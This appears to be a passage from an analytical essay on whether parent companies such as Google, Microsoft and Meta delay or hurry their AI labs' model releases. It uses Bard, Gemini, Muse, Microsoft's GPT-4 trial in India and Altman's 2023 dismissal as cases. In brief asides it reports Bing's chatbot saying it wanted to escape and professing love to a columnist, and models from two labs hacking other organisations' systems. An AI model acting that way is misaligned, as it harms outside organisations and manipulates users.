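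On a more charitable reading, independence would have achieved less than the founders hoped. An independent DeepMind could have kept its own models off the market for as long as its board wanted, but Google would have kept building models with Google Brain, and DeepMind would have had no say in those. Through the merger, Hassabis and his colleagues gave up a veto they had never securely held and gained day-to-day responsibility for the models that Google puts into its products. That could have been a good trade if they wanted to make powerful AI safer, and not just to avoid contributing to harm themselves.

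The two readings predict the same outcome for most releases, because they don't differ when the lab's leaders and Google's chief executive agree on whether to launch a model. Even the months-long delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro doesn't show which reading is right, because some people at the company told Axios that low morale was partly to blame.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when the lab wants to delay a release and the parent doesn't. If unenforceable promises lapse, the parent should win nearly all of these disputes, and win more often as the model becomes more valuable. Delays for safety should be short, or happen when the parent has its own reasons to wait, such as fear of a scandal. If integration gave the lab real influence, its leaders should win some disputes over commercially important models, and their objections should change products well beyond the lab, including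 some built by other parts of Google.

Personal influence can disappear when people change jobs. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind since its early days and may care about safety as much as Hassabis does, but his power to act on it depends on Pichai's support. A board with outside members could at least have kept its powers when the lab changed leaders.

DeepMind's staff have some leverage even without a contract, because they can leave. By August 2026 Google had lost Noam Shazeer, who had jointly led Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the day Hassabis changed jobs. Google therefore has good reason to listen if its best researchers say a model isn't ready. This leverage is limited, though, because researchers also leave for money, for better projects or because they are tired, and once they have left they can't stop Google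 from releasing anything.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, chose to leave on the same day that Hassabis stepped aside, and a Google spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected. Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, and he said that being outside a public company would let it make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in it and supply its cloud computing. Dean therefore starts with something close to what DeepMind's founders had asked for, a separate company with Google's funding and computing. Google's influence over him will depend on the size of its stake and the terms of the computing contract.

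## Do labs inside large companies hold models back?

A parent company makes the final decision on its lab's releases, and may speed them up or delay them. A large company has a reputation to protect, can lose a lot of money in court, and usually has enough other income to do without a new model for a while. A start-up may have none of these reasons for caution. But if a competitor's AI product threatens the parent's main source of income, the parent may want a release more urgently than the lab does. Google has been in both positions, and moved from one to the other within a few weeks.

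### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had chatbots for years before it let the public use one freely. It announced one, Meena, in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times report. Google also kept a later system, LaMDA, from general use. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research executive, defended this policy in an interview about four weeks before ChatGPT came out. He said it would not be responsible at this stage to let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

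Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" if it gave people wrong information, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* quotes his reply from CNBC. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that executives also cited the company's size and worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong.

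Dean's comparison illustrates how a parent company can make a lab more cautious. A false answer hurts Google more than it hurts a start-up, because people already rely on Google for facts and advertisers pay to reach those people. But this caution mainly protects Google's reputation, and it protects users only when harm to them would also embarrass Google.

Google's leaders have since given other reasons for the delay. In 2025 Pichai said that the chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that people would not have accepted it from Google, Fortune (2025) reported. He has also said that Google chose to wait because of safety concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). Co-founder Sergey Brin was more critical, saying that Google had underinvested in AI and was "too scared" to release chatbots because they "say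 dumb things", according to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*.

Dean's explanation deserves the most weight because he gave it at the time. By 2026 Pichai had an obvious reason to prefer a story about safety to one about a missed opportunity. All of these motives probably played some part, since a chatbot that invents facts is both a poor product and a risk to its users.

In December 2022 Google's senior leaders declared a "code red". Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, describes what followed, based on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. The leaders decided that the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an experiment. Jen Gennai, who ran AI governance, told the staff who checked products against Google's ethical principles that they might have to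 compromise. Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. Engineers still needed 100% for child safety, but for fairness (the company's term for reducing bias) Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough.

Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, also told a council of research and safety executives that Pichai was pushing hard for releases and that they should fast-track AI projects. Gennai, who was at the meeting, later recalled him saying "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line". The company's most senior lawyer was asking for speed, even though legal exposure is supposed to be one of the things that makes large companies careful.

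Google employees tested the chatbot, by then called Bard. One reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. Another asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March 2023, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release, but she removed that recommendation from their report and played down the risks, according to people who spoke to the Times.

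Gennai disputes part of this. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list, and that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead. She passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch. On either account, the reviewers could advise against the release but not stop it, and some of the people who could stop it were responsible for Google's products.

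Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Fortune (2023) reported that Google limited how much each person could use the chatbot and put it on a separate site from its search engine. Some employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google still took precautions, even though competition had made the launch urgent.

It's less clear how much sooner Bard came out because of ChatGPT. Pichai said in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". Bard followed ChatGPT by less than four months, so if he meant a few months after ChatGPT, the code red hardly changed the date. That is hard to reconcile with Walker's instructions and the lower scores for fairness. Perhaps Google would have launched a better chatbot that same spring, but it seems more likely that the company would have taken longer.

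### Microsoft's hurried chatbot and withdrawn model

Part of the pressure on Google came from Microsoft, which added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. OpenAI supplied the technology, but Microsoft decided to put it into Bing. In 2022 Microsoft's own ethicists had warned that such a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, concluded that summer that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt AI, according to Communications Today.

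Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email the following March that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about problems the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, sometimes with a head start of only weeks. That month Microsoft laid off what remained of one of its largest ethics teams. Natasha Crampton, its head of responsible AI, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics, and that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by linking it to search results.

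Microsoft saw a chance to take customers from Google, which dominated search. Microsoft earned most of its money elsewhere, so it was not defending its main business and could have waited. An owner can therefore be in a hurry even when nobody is threatening it.

In April 2024, Microsoft deleted one of its own models, WizardLM 2, within hours of its release. Researchers at the company's Asian laboratory had published it with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Android Authority reported that the researchers apologised and said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step. In a press report that Slashdot quotes, an employee said Microsoft's policy also required approval from its Deployment Safety Board, which tests whether a model can do harmful things such as producing violent content.

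The episode shows that Microsoft was willing to enforce its rule, but only after the researchers had published a model without following it. By the time Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2, several people had already downloaded it, and copies spread across the internet, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A developer can withdraw a model effectively only if it hasn't released the weights.

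Microsoft also gave up very little by deleting WizardLM 2, a free research model with no paying customers. Cancelling Bing's chatbot would have meant abandoning a product that the chief executive had spent months promoting inside the company. The same safety rule may work well for minor models and badly for important ones, and the WizardLM 2 case is evidence only about minor models.

### Releases ahead of their safety reports

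Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model. A week later, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", according to Fortune (2025). Google published a model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. The detailed results followed on 28 April. Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking, TIME reported.

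Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said this was an "experimental" release, and that Google would collect feedback from a limited launch and publish the model card with the full launch. But Google had already made the model available to hundreds of millions of free users, and had said it wanted to get the model into people's hands "asap". Google had also called Bard an experiment two years earlier. In both cases, calling the model experimental allowed Google to release it to the public before meeting the company's usual standards for a finished product.

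In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The complaint concerned promises that Google and other developers had made at an international summit in 2024 to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as governments had taken part in testing. Google replied that it was keeping its promises.

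PauseAI says Google broke only the spirit of its commitments by publishing the report late, but explicitly violated them by not saying whether governments had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when reporters asked. Google later told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but only after the release.

That detail matters more for release decisions than the missing paperwork. Google may well have tested the model properly and written up the results late. But government testers who first see a model after its launch can't persuade anyone to delay it. If they find a serious problem, Google has to fix or withdraw a model that people are already using.

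Ownership doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI had no parent company, yet it also took 22 days to publish a safety report after releasing its Deep Research tool in February 2025. Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one. Competition between developers explains these cases better than Alphabet's ownership of DeepMind does.

xAI did worse on this measure. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and had published no safety report by the end of August. Elon Musk was both xAI's controlling owner and its chief executive, and the company did not yet belong to SpaceX. So no larger parent could have hurried xAI or restrained it. Musk could have delayed Grok 4 without asking anybody's permission, and no manager at xAI could have forced him to. The absence of a report doesn't prove that xAI skipped the tests, but it left outsiders with no way to check.

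In September 2026, Musk backed a call from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for slower AI development, according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026). Supporting an industry-wide slowdown requires much less sacrifice than delaying one's own model, so his support is weak evidence of how he would treat a risky version of Grok.

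### Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google's most prominent recent delay was mainly due to the model's quality. In May 2026 the company said it would launch Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, in June. It missed that date because the model was not good enough at writing and correcting code, according to a Bloomberg report that Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* summarises. Google added more programming examples to the training data in late June. When that didn't help enough, it restarted training.

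In August the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google might have shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. It noted that Gemini had fallen to eighth place among AI labs on a widely used index of model performance, according to 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). Google eventually moved on to Gemini 4 Argon and left 3.5 Pro unreleased.

Abandoning a flagship model is expensive, but Google's income from search and advertising surely made it easier. A lab that needed new sales to pay for its computing power might have launched the weaker model and hoped to improve it later. Google also had little to gain from selling a model that programmers would consider worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The decision shows that Google can afford to delay a release by several months, but not that it would do so for safety if the model were good enough to sell.

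A wealthy parent company keeps a lab from running out of money, but the lab's managers can still be blamed for a delay. Alphabet could easily afford the delay, yet its shares fell by about 4% on 16 July as the news spread. Three weeks later, Google replaced DeepMind's leadership and told staff to move faster.

Google announced Argon on 30 September. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google first offered the model to selected cybersecurity partners through Fairwind, a programme that vets organisations and admits only approved teams. Partners may not resell or share their access. Google gave no date for a public release.

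In mid-October, after a wait of about two weeks, Google opened Argon to developers and businesses that pay for its API and to Pro and Ultra subscribers, but not to free users. It had continued to test the model in the meantime, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

The restriction to Fairwind partners looks like a real safety measure. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so defenders benefit from getting it first. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos 5 for similar reasons in June. But two weeks is a short head start for organisations that may need months to repair their software.

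Keeping free users out after that probably had more to do with money. The Pro plan costs $20 a month in the US, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*, which would deter few serious attackers. Limiting the model to paying customers saves Google the expense of running it for everyone else. Google had also said at the announcement that paying customers would come first, so nothing it found in the two weeks of testing led to that order.

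Google had strong commercial reasons to shorten the restriction. After months of being behind, it had a model, Argon, that matched GPT-6 Astra on the same performance index and cost less per task. Google's new leaders had been told to speed up, but they still began with a restricted release. They were cautious despite some competitive pressure, though it isn't known whether DeepMind's safety testers asked for the two-week restriction or a much longer one.

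### Meta's delay of Muse

The longest delay that any of these companies attributes mainly to safety is Meta's. On 15 September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post in full. Meta uses the name Muse for several AI models, but Infobae identifies the delayed product as a personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. The post supports this, since it is mostly about whether people can trust agents to do what they ask.

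Zuckerberg gave two commercial reasons for caution. People won't want agents that disobey them, so a lab that neglects this problem will fall behind, and labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He said the delay was right "for people and for us". His reasoning is close to the argument that a large parent makes a lab more careful, and he controls the parent. Meta has many users who could be harmed and a lot of money to lose in court.

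The argument is strongest for harm to Meta's own customers, who can complain, leave or sue if their agent sends private messages to the wrong people. It is weaker when an agent harms a stranger, who may never learn which company's model was responsible. Such incentives have also not always been enough. OpenAI and Anthropic also want obedient models and can be sued, but both had models that hacked into other organisations' systems that summer.

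Zuckerberg's post is also the only substantial evidence for the delay. He did not give the original launch date or describe any fault that Meta had found. Amodei had just called for developers to slow down together, and Zuckerberg was arguing that each lab could manage its own pace, so a long delay that Meta had chosen for itself supported his argument. The delay may well have happened as he described, but outsiders can't tell how much of it was spent on security and how much on finishing the product.

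Nobody at Meta could easily have overruled Mark Zuckerberg, whether he chose to release the agent or delay it, because he runs the company and holds most of the shareholders' votes. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so delaying the agent did not put its income at immediate risk.

Meta has also changed how much control it keeps after a release. It let anyone download the weights of its Llama models, so it could never fully withdraw them. Microsoft had the same problem with WizardLM 2. Meta has kept the weights of some newer models to itself, which lets it restrict or withdraw them if something goes wrong. But closed weights also stop competitors from building on Meta's work for free, so the change isn't good evidence that the company has become more cautious.

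### Does a parent's other income make delay affordable?

The usual argument for ownership is that a lab inside a rich company can delay a release because it doesn't depend on sales of its latest model. Suppose Northgate, the software company in the invented case, has bought all of Alder and takes in $5 billion a month from office software. Alder's three-month delay still costs $300 million compared with launching, but that is 2% of the $15 billion Northgate takes in from office software over those months. Northgate can cover the loss without raising money.

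Now suppose a competitor launches an AI assistant, and Northgate's managers expect to lose 5% of their software revenue permanently unless they respond within three months. That would cost $250 million a month, or $3 billion in the first year. Northgate could still afford the delay without running out of cash, but waiting now puts ten times as much money at risk as before. All of the extra loss would come from the software business, whose revenue was supposed to let Alder take its time.

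The table compares the main cases where a parent company held back or withdrew a model. The last column is a judgement about what the company stood to lose by waiting.

| Model | How long | Main reason given | What waiting put at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Meena and LaMDA | More than two years | Wrong answers and damage to Google's reputation | Little, until ChatGPT threatened search |
| Microsoft's WizardLM 2 | Withdrawn within hours | A missed test | Almost nothing |
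| Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro | Never released | Weak coding | Customers and investors' confidence, though a weak launch risked both too |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | About two weeks for paying users | Priority for vetted cybersecurity partners | Sales of a competitive model |
| Meta's Muse | "Several months" | Safety and security | Ground lost to other companies' agents, but little advertising income |

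Google waited longest to release models when it seemed to have the least to lose by waiting. Once ChatGPT threatened its search business, Google released Bard against its reviewers' advice, even though it could afford a delay just as easily as it could a month earlier. It had become less willing to wait, for reasons that had little to do with its finances.

A lab doesn't need a rich parent to hold a model back. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, while it was raising money from investors. Those delays cost OpenAI a larger share of its income than a similar delay would cost Google. A parent's money probably matters most for long delays, which a lab without reserves could not survive, but too few long delays are on record to test this properly.

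The record may also omit some of the caution inside large companies. A start-up has to tell customers and investors about its next model to win their support, so they notice when it is late. Google or Meta can leave a finished model unannounced for a year without outsiders counting it as a delay. Google's caution with LaMDA became a public issue mainly because ChatGPT succeeded.

Pressure to release is hard to see for a related reason. Much of what outsiders know about Bard comes from employees who gave reporters documents and recordings. Nothing as detailed has emerged about Argon or Muse, so the 2026 decisions may look more careful partly because of who has described them.

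Settling the question would require a case in which a parent company held back a finished, competitive model for months for safety reasons while rivals took its customers. Muse is the closest case. If Meta published the original launch date and what its testers found, outsiders could judge whether the agent was ready to sell when Meta decided to wait.

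## How much power did Microsoft have over OpenAI's releases before 2025?

Unlike Google, which can settle an argument about a launch internally, Microsoft and OpenAI were separate companies. They sold products built on the same models, so either could release a model while the other still had doubts. Microsoft reportedly did so twice within a few months, first in a quiet trial in India in 2022 and then with the Bing chatbot in February 2023.

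Much of what outsiders know about the partnership comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its leaders and Microsoft, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk claims that OpenAI gave up its charitable mission to enrich its insiders and Microsoft. He has a competing AI company, and most of the important witnesses had money or a reputation at stake. But the case made contract terms and private messages public, and people had to answer questions under oath about events they had mostly discussed only with reporters.

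### What Microsoft paid for

Microsoft made three large investments in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, each accompanied by a technology agreement. The terms below are undisputed and come from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling that sent most of Musk's claims to trial.

| Agreement | Investment | Most that Microsoft could receive | Technology terms |
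|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | Microsoft builds a supercomputer, becomes the only cloud supplier and gets an exclusive licence to one model for a year |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | More supercomputers and wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | More supercomputers and wider rights again |

The three maximums add up to $92 billion. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the company's board that figure as the projected return, GeekWire reported from the trial. Microsoft could collect that money only if OpenAI became very profitable.

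The bargain centred on computing power. Microsoft (2019) announced the first deal as an exclusive computing partnership, and OpenAI's payments for cloud services became one of the ways Microsoft earned money from it. A developer with only one supplier of computing power needs that supplier's help to launch anything popular, because more customers require more machines. OpenAI's examples of Microsoft using its leverage are still redacted in the British decision, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft ever held back capacity to influence a launch.

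Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, and had to take scarce machines away from its own AI teams. He called the result a "massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft went on to outgrow it. That fear explains why Nadella cared so much about access to OpenAI's technology, which Microsoft would need in order to carry on if the partnership failed.

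### What Microsoft could do without OpenAI's consent

Microsoft could not order OpenAI to release a model. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's investment gave it no vote on how managers ran OpenAI, and that the nonprofit's board kept control. But Microsoft won a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its own sales of the technology, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from Nadella's testimony. The launch date of an important model would presumably count, but nobody has published the clause.

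Microsoft had more power to forbid releases. During the exclusive year under the 2019 licence, OpenAI could not make the licensed model open source, meaning free for anyone to use and modify. This limited OpenAI's choices, but it also kept the model from spreading so widely that it could not be withdrawn, as WizardLM 2 later did. In 2020, Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Musk complained publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

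Microsoft reportedly had a second veto, over OpenAI merging with a safer competitor, which would have been harder to defend on safety grounds. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had pushed for a "merge and assist" clause in its charter. If another developer came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and give that developer its resources. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Amodei wrote in his notes that this was his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations, and that he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. Under those terms, OpenAI could still have paused its own work, but it would have needed Microsoft's agreement to hand that work to a more careful competitor.

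The licence mattered most because it let Microsoft, as well as OpenAI, release the models. Microsoft also gained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, where Microsoft's engineers could learn how to run the models well and correct their faults. A company that has only a finished model may not know how to do either.

Under the early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to anything OpenAI developed after reaching AGI, though the 2025 restructuring gave it some. Like the ethics board that DeepMind's founders reportedly won from Google, this exclusion protected the developer's control of a system that nobody had yet built. It didn't protect OpenAI's control of GPT-4, which both companies wanted to sell.

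The published terms don't show whether Microsoft could use a new model as soon as OpenAI finished training it or had to wait for some form of approval, which is what would matter most in a dispute. The 2019 licence covered one model for one year. Later agreements widened Microsoft's rights, but the court's summary doesn't describe how. It's also unclear whether OpenAI could have gone to court, or withheld its next model, if Microsoft launched one too early.

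OpenAI had a good deal of freedom over its own releases. It gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Microsoft was then starting to put OpenAI's models into Bing, and some of its employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Others thought Microsoft could learn from the public's experience with ChatGPT. If Microsoft had a right to stop the launch, it didn't use it, despite the risk to its own product.

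### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review models before either company released one. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a document for the British government's AI safety summit that November. The companies had set up its procedures in 2021, when no law required them to.

A review began when a model passed capability thresholds that the companies had defined together. It came before the model's "first release or downstream deployment", so it was meant to cover Microsoft's use of the model in its own products as well as OpenAI's launch. The review included finding out what the model could do. Staff also documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Their methods included adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and sometimes evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft wrote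 that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4, but did not say when.

Microsoft then ran a second review, testing the model inside the finished product, where engineers can add filters and other protections. This division of work was sensible because a model that is fairly safe behind one interface may be much less safe behind another.

The description is clear about what the board examined but much less so about the board's power. It omits the thresholds, the board's membership and what happened if the two companies disagreed. If both companies had to approve every release, OpenAI could have used the board to stop Microsoft, but if the board only gave advice, Microsoft could have ignored it. What Microsoft did in India suggests that the board's approval was optional in practice.

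### The trial in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, months before OpenAI released the model. It did so without the users' knowledge or the joint safety board's approval, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), another summary of the New Yorker investigation.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test informally, when someone told one of them, Tasha McCauley, after a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it during the meeting. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

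*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, supports the main claim. It also reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

Madhyamam reports both that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test and that Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if some OpenAI staff knew of the plan and the directors did not, but Madhyamam doesn't say who gave the advice or when.

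Microsoft changed its account of its tests in India. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". That may well have been true, but it left out what happened in 2022. Its spokesman Frank Shaw later told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Madhyamam reports that, after the New Yorker published its investigation in April 2026, Microsoft confirmed that the tests had involved GPT-4. The confirmation matters because without it the story would depend on former insiders, several of whom had fallen out with Altman.

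The joint review was supposed to come before anyone outside the companies used the model, including people in a trial limited to one country. Microsoft could argue that a small trial is still a careful way to introduce a new model, since faults appear while few people are using it.

Nobody seems to have faced consequences for skipping the review. In January 2023, after the 2022 test, OpenAI accepted another $10 billion from Microsoft and expanded Microsoft's rights to its technology. OpenAI's managers may not have thought the breach was serious, or they may have needed the money and computing power too badly to object. Either way, Microsoft had little reason to expect trouble if it ignored OpenAI's next call for caution.

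### Bing Chat

Within weeks, the two companies disagreed again, this time over a Bing chatbot built on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI warned Microsoft about the chatbot's risks, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Business Standard summarised, but Microsoft launched it in February 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 itself in March, so the public first used the model in a Microsoft product.

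The chatbot gave early users inaccurate and biased answers, and its behavior got worse in long conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine and that it loved him. It also claimed that he was unhappily married. Both companies then hurried to reassure the public.

Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft reacted by limiting each conversation to five turns. The limit was crude but reasonable, because the strangest behaviour tended to come late in long conversations. Microsoft had also opened the chatbot to a limited number of people at first. It later listed both measures among its precautions, along with content filters, hidden instructions to the model and links to the websites used for an answer.

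Users in India had seen similar faults in November 2022, three months before the launch. It isn't certain that GPT-4 produced those conversations. But if it did, Microsoft had a warning from users as well as from OpenAI, and still didn't delay the launch long enough to fix the problem.

Microsoft said it had worked with OpenAI on testing the model and then had its own experts attack the chatbot in many rounds before the preview, so it would be unfair to say that it ignored safety. The joint board may have approved the launch. OpenAI's staff could have seen the same test results and judged the risk differently, and no one has shown that Bing Chat caused serious harm.

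When OpenAI thought Bing Chat, which was built on its newest model, wasn't ready, it could warn Microsoft but did not stop the release. Waiting delayed only OpenAI's own version, as could happen to Alder in the invented case. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had no legal right to stop Bing Chat or had the right and chose not to use it.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board could dismiss the company's chief executive, although it could not control Microsoft's products. On 17 November 2023, it voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman. The directors relied partly on a report by one of them, Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing AGI safely.

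Microsoft's Indian trial was one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that former directors gave a broader reason in court, saying they had removed him over his honesty, his candour and his "resistance to board oversight".

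Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no warning that the board would fire Altman. Someone pulled Nadella out of a meeting to tell him, and he testified that he asked for a reason but never got a full explanation, according to The Wealth Advisor. He feared that Altman or members of his team would join a competitor such as Google or start a new company, Redmondmag (2026) reported.

Over the following weekend Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. Microsoft already ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, so employees who accepted could expect suitable machines. Hundreds said they would leave for Microsoft. Five days after the dismissal the board voted to bring Altman back, with Sutskever now in favour.

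Microsoft also had some influence over who joined the board afterwards. Nadella objected to two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. OpenAI later appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, one of the people he had suggested. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the new directors, according to California Insider.

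### Why Altman came back

One explanation is that Microsoft forced the board to give way. It had the machines, a licence to OpenAI's technology and enough money to employ everyone who left. Nadella had also claimed that Microsoft had the rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. Those rights made its job offer far more threatening than one from Google would have been, because OpenAI's researchers could have gone on working with much of the same technology at Microsoft.

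Nadella's testimony supports part of this account by showing that Microsoft wanted Altman back and worked for his return. According to The American Bazaar (2026), he called the board's handling of the affair "amateur city" and described himself as the adult who had to get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return. He was "very worried" that all the staff would leave, which he thought would be bad for both companies. He didn't describe threatening to cut off OpenAI's computing power or funding, but he probably wouldn't have volunteered that if he had made such a threat.

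The employees also had their own reasons for threatening to leave. OpenAI's for-profit arm gave them a share in its future returns, up to a cap, and that share might have become worthless if the company collapsed. Some surely liked Altman or thought the board had treated him badly. On this view, the employees made the threat for their own reasons, though Microsoft gave them somewhere to go.

The directors weakened their own position by failing to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go, and by not giving even OpenAI's largest investor a full explanation. They had at least two specific complaints about safety reviews, one over the Indian trial and one over the three improvements to GPT-4. An employee who knew about these complaints might have seen the dismissal as a defence of OpenAI's safety rules, but to others it looked like a quarrel among a few people at the top.

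Sutskever had written the case against Altman and knew it better than anyone, yet he said he changed his vote because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called the change "a Hail Mary". A fuller explanation might have made fewer of the staff want to leave, but once they were ready to go, it would therefore not have been enough to keep the board together. Sutskever didn't say that he changed his vote because Microsoft told him to.

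Most plausibly, Microsoft played a large but indirect role. Without its job offer, angry employees would have had to find new jobs one by one, or wait while Altman raised money and rented machines. Microsoft removed that difficulty over a weekend. Yet if most of the staff had sided with the board, the same offer would have brought Microsoft only Altman and a few of his friends. Microsoft didn't need a board vote because the board depended on employees who could take their work elsewhere.

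Microsoft's executives may have grasped this early. Notes from an October 2020 meeting include the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge took as presumably referring to OpenAI. The phrase was an exaggeration legally, and also in practice, since OpenAI later launched ChatGPT at short notice. But the notes suggest how Microsoft's leaders thought about the partnership in private.

### Would a delayed model have caused the same revolt?

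The board dismissed Altman mainly because it didn't trust him, not because he wanted to launch a particular model, so the events that followed are weaker evidence of Microsoft's power over releases than they may seem.

Delaying a release would usually anger employees less than Altman's firing did in 2023. They may lose a bonus or some pride if their model comes out three months late, but they keep their jobs and their chief executive. Many of them might agree with the delay, especially if they had seen the test results. Microsoft would also find it harder to recruit people by promising to launch a model that their colleagues considered unsafe. So the staff's support for Altman doesn't show that they would have revolted over a delay.

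The crisis is relevant to a harder case, in which the board wants to hold a model back and the chief executive refuses. A board normally enforces its decisions through its power to replace the chief executive. OpenAI's board used that power once and had to reverse itself within five days. After that reversal, a chief executive has less to fear from ignoring the board, and directors may not try to stop him.

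The effect of a staff walkout depends largely on whether the new employer already has the model and the right to sell it. Suppose Alder's directors refuse to release a model, and the 200 people who built it threaten to move to Northgate. If Northgate has no copy, the staff would have to build another model, which might take a year, so the directors would still gain a long delay. If Northgate already has a copy and a licence to sell it, the staff could launch the model within weeks, and the directors would lose both their employees and the delay. OpenAI in 2023 was closer to the second case, but the limits of Microsoft's licence are unpublished, so it is impossible to say how close.

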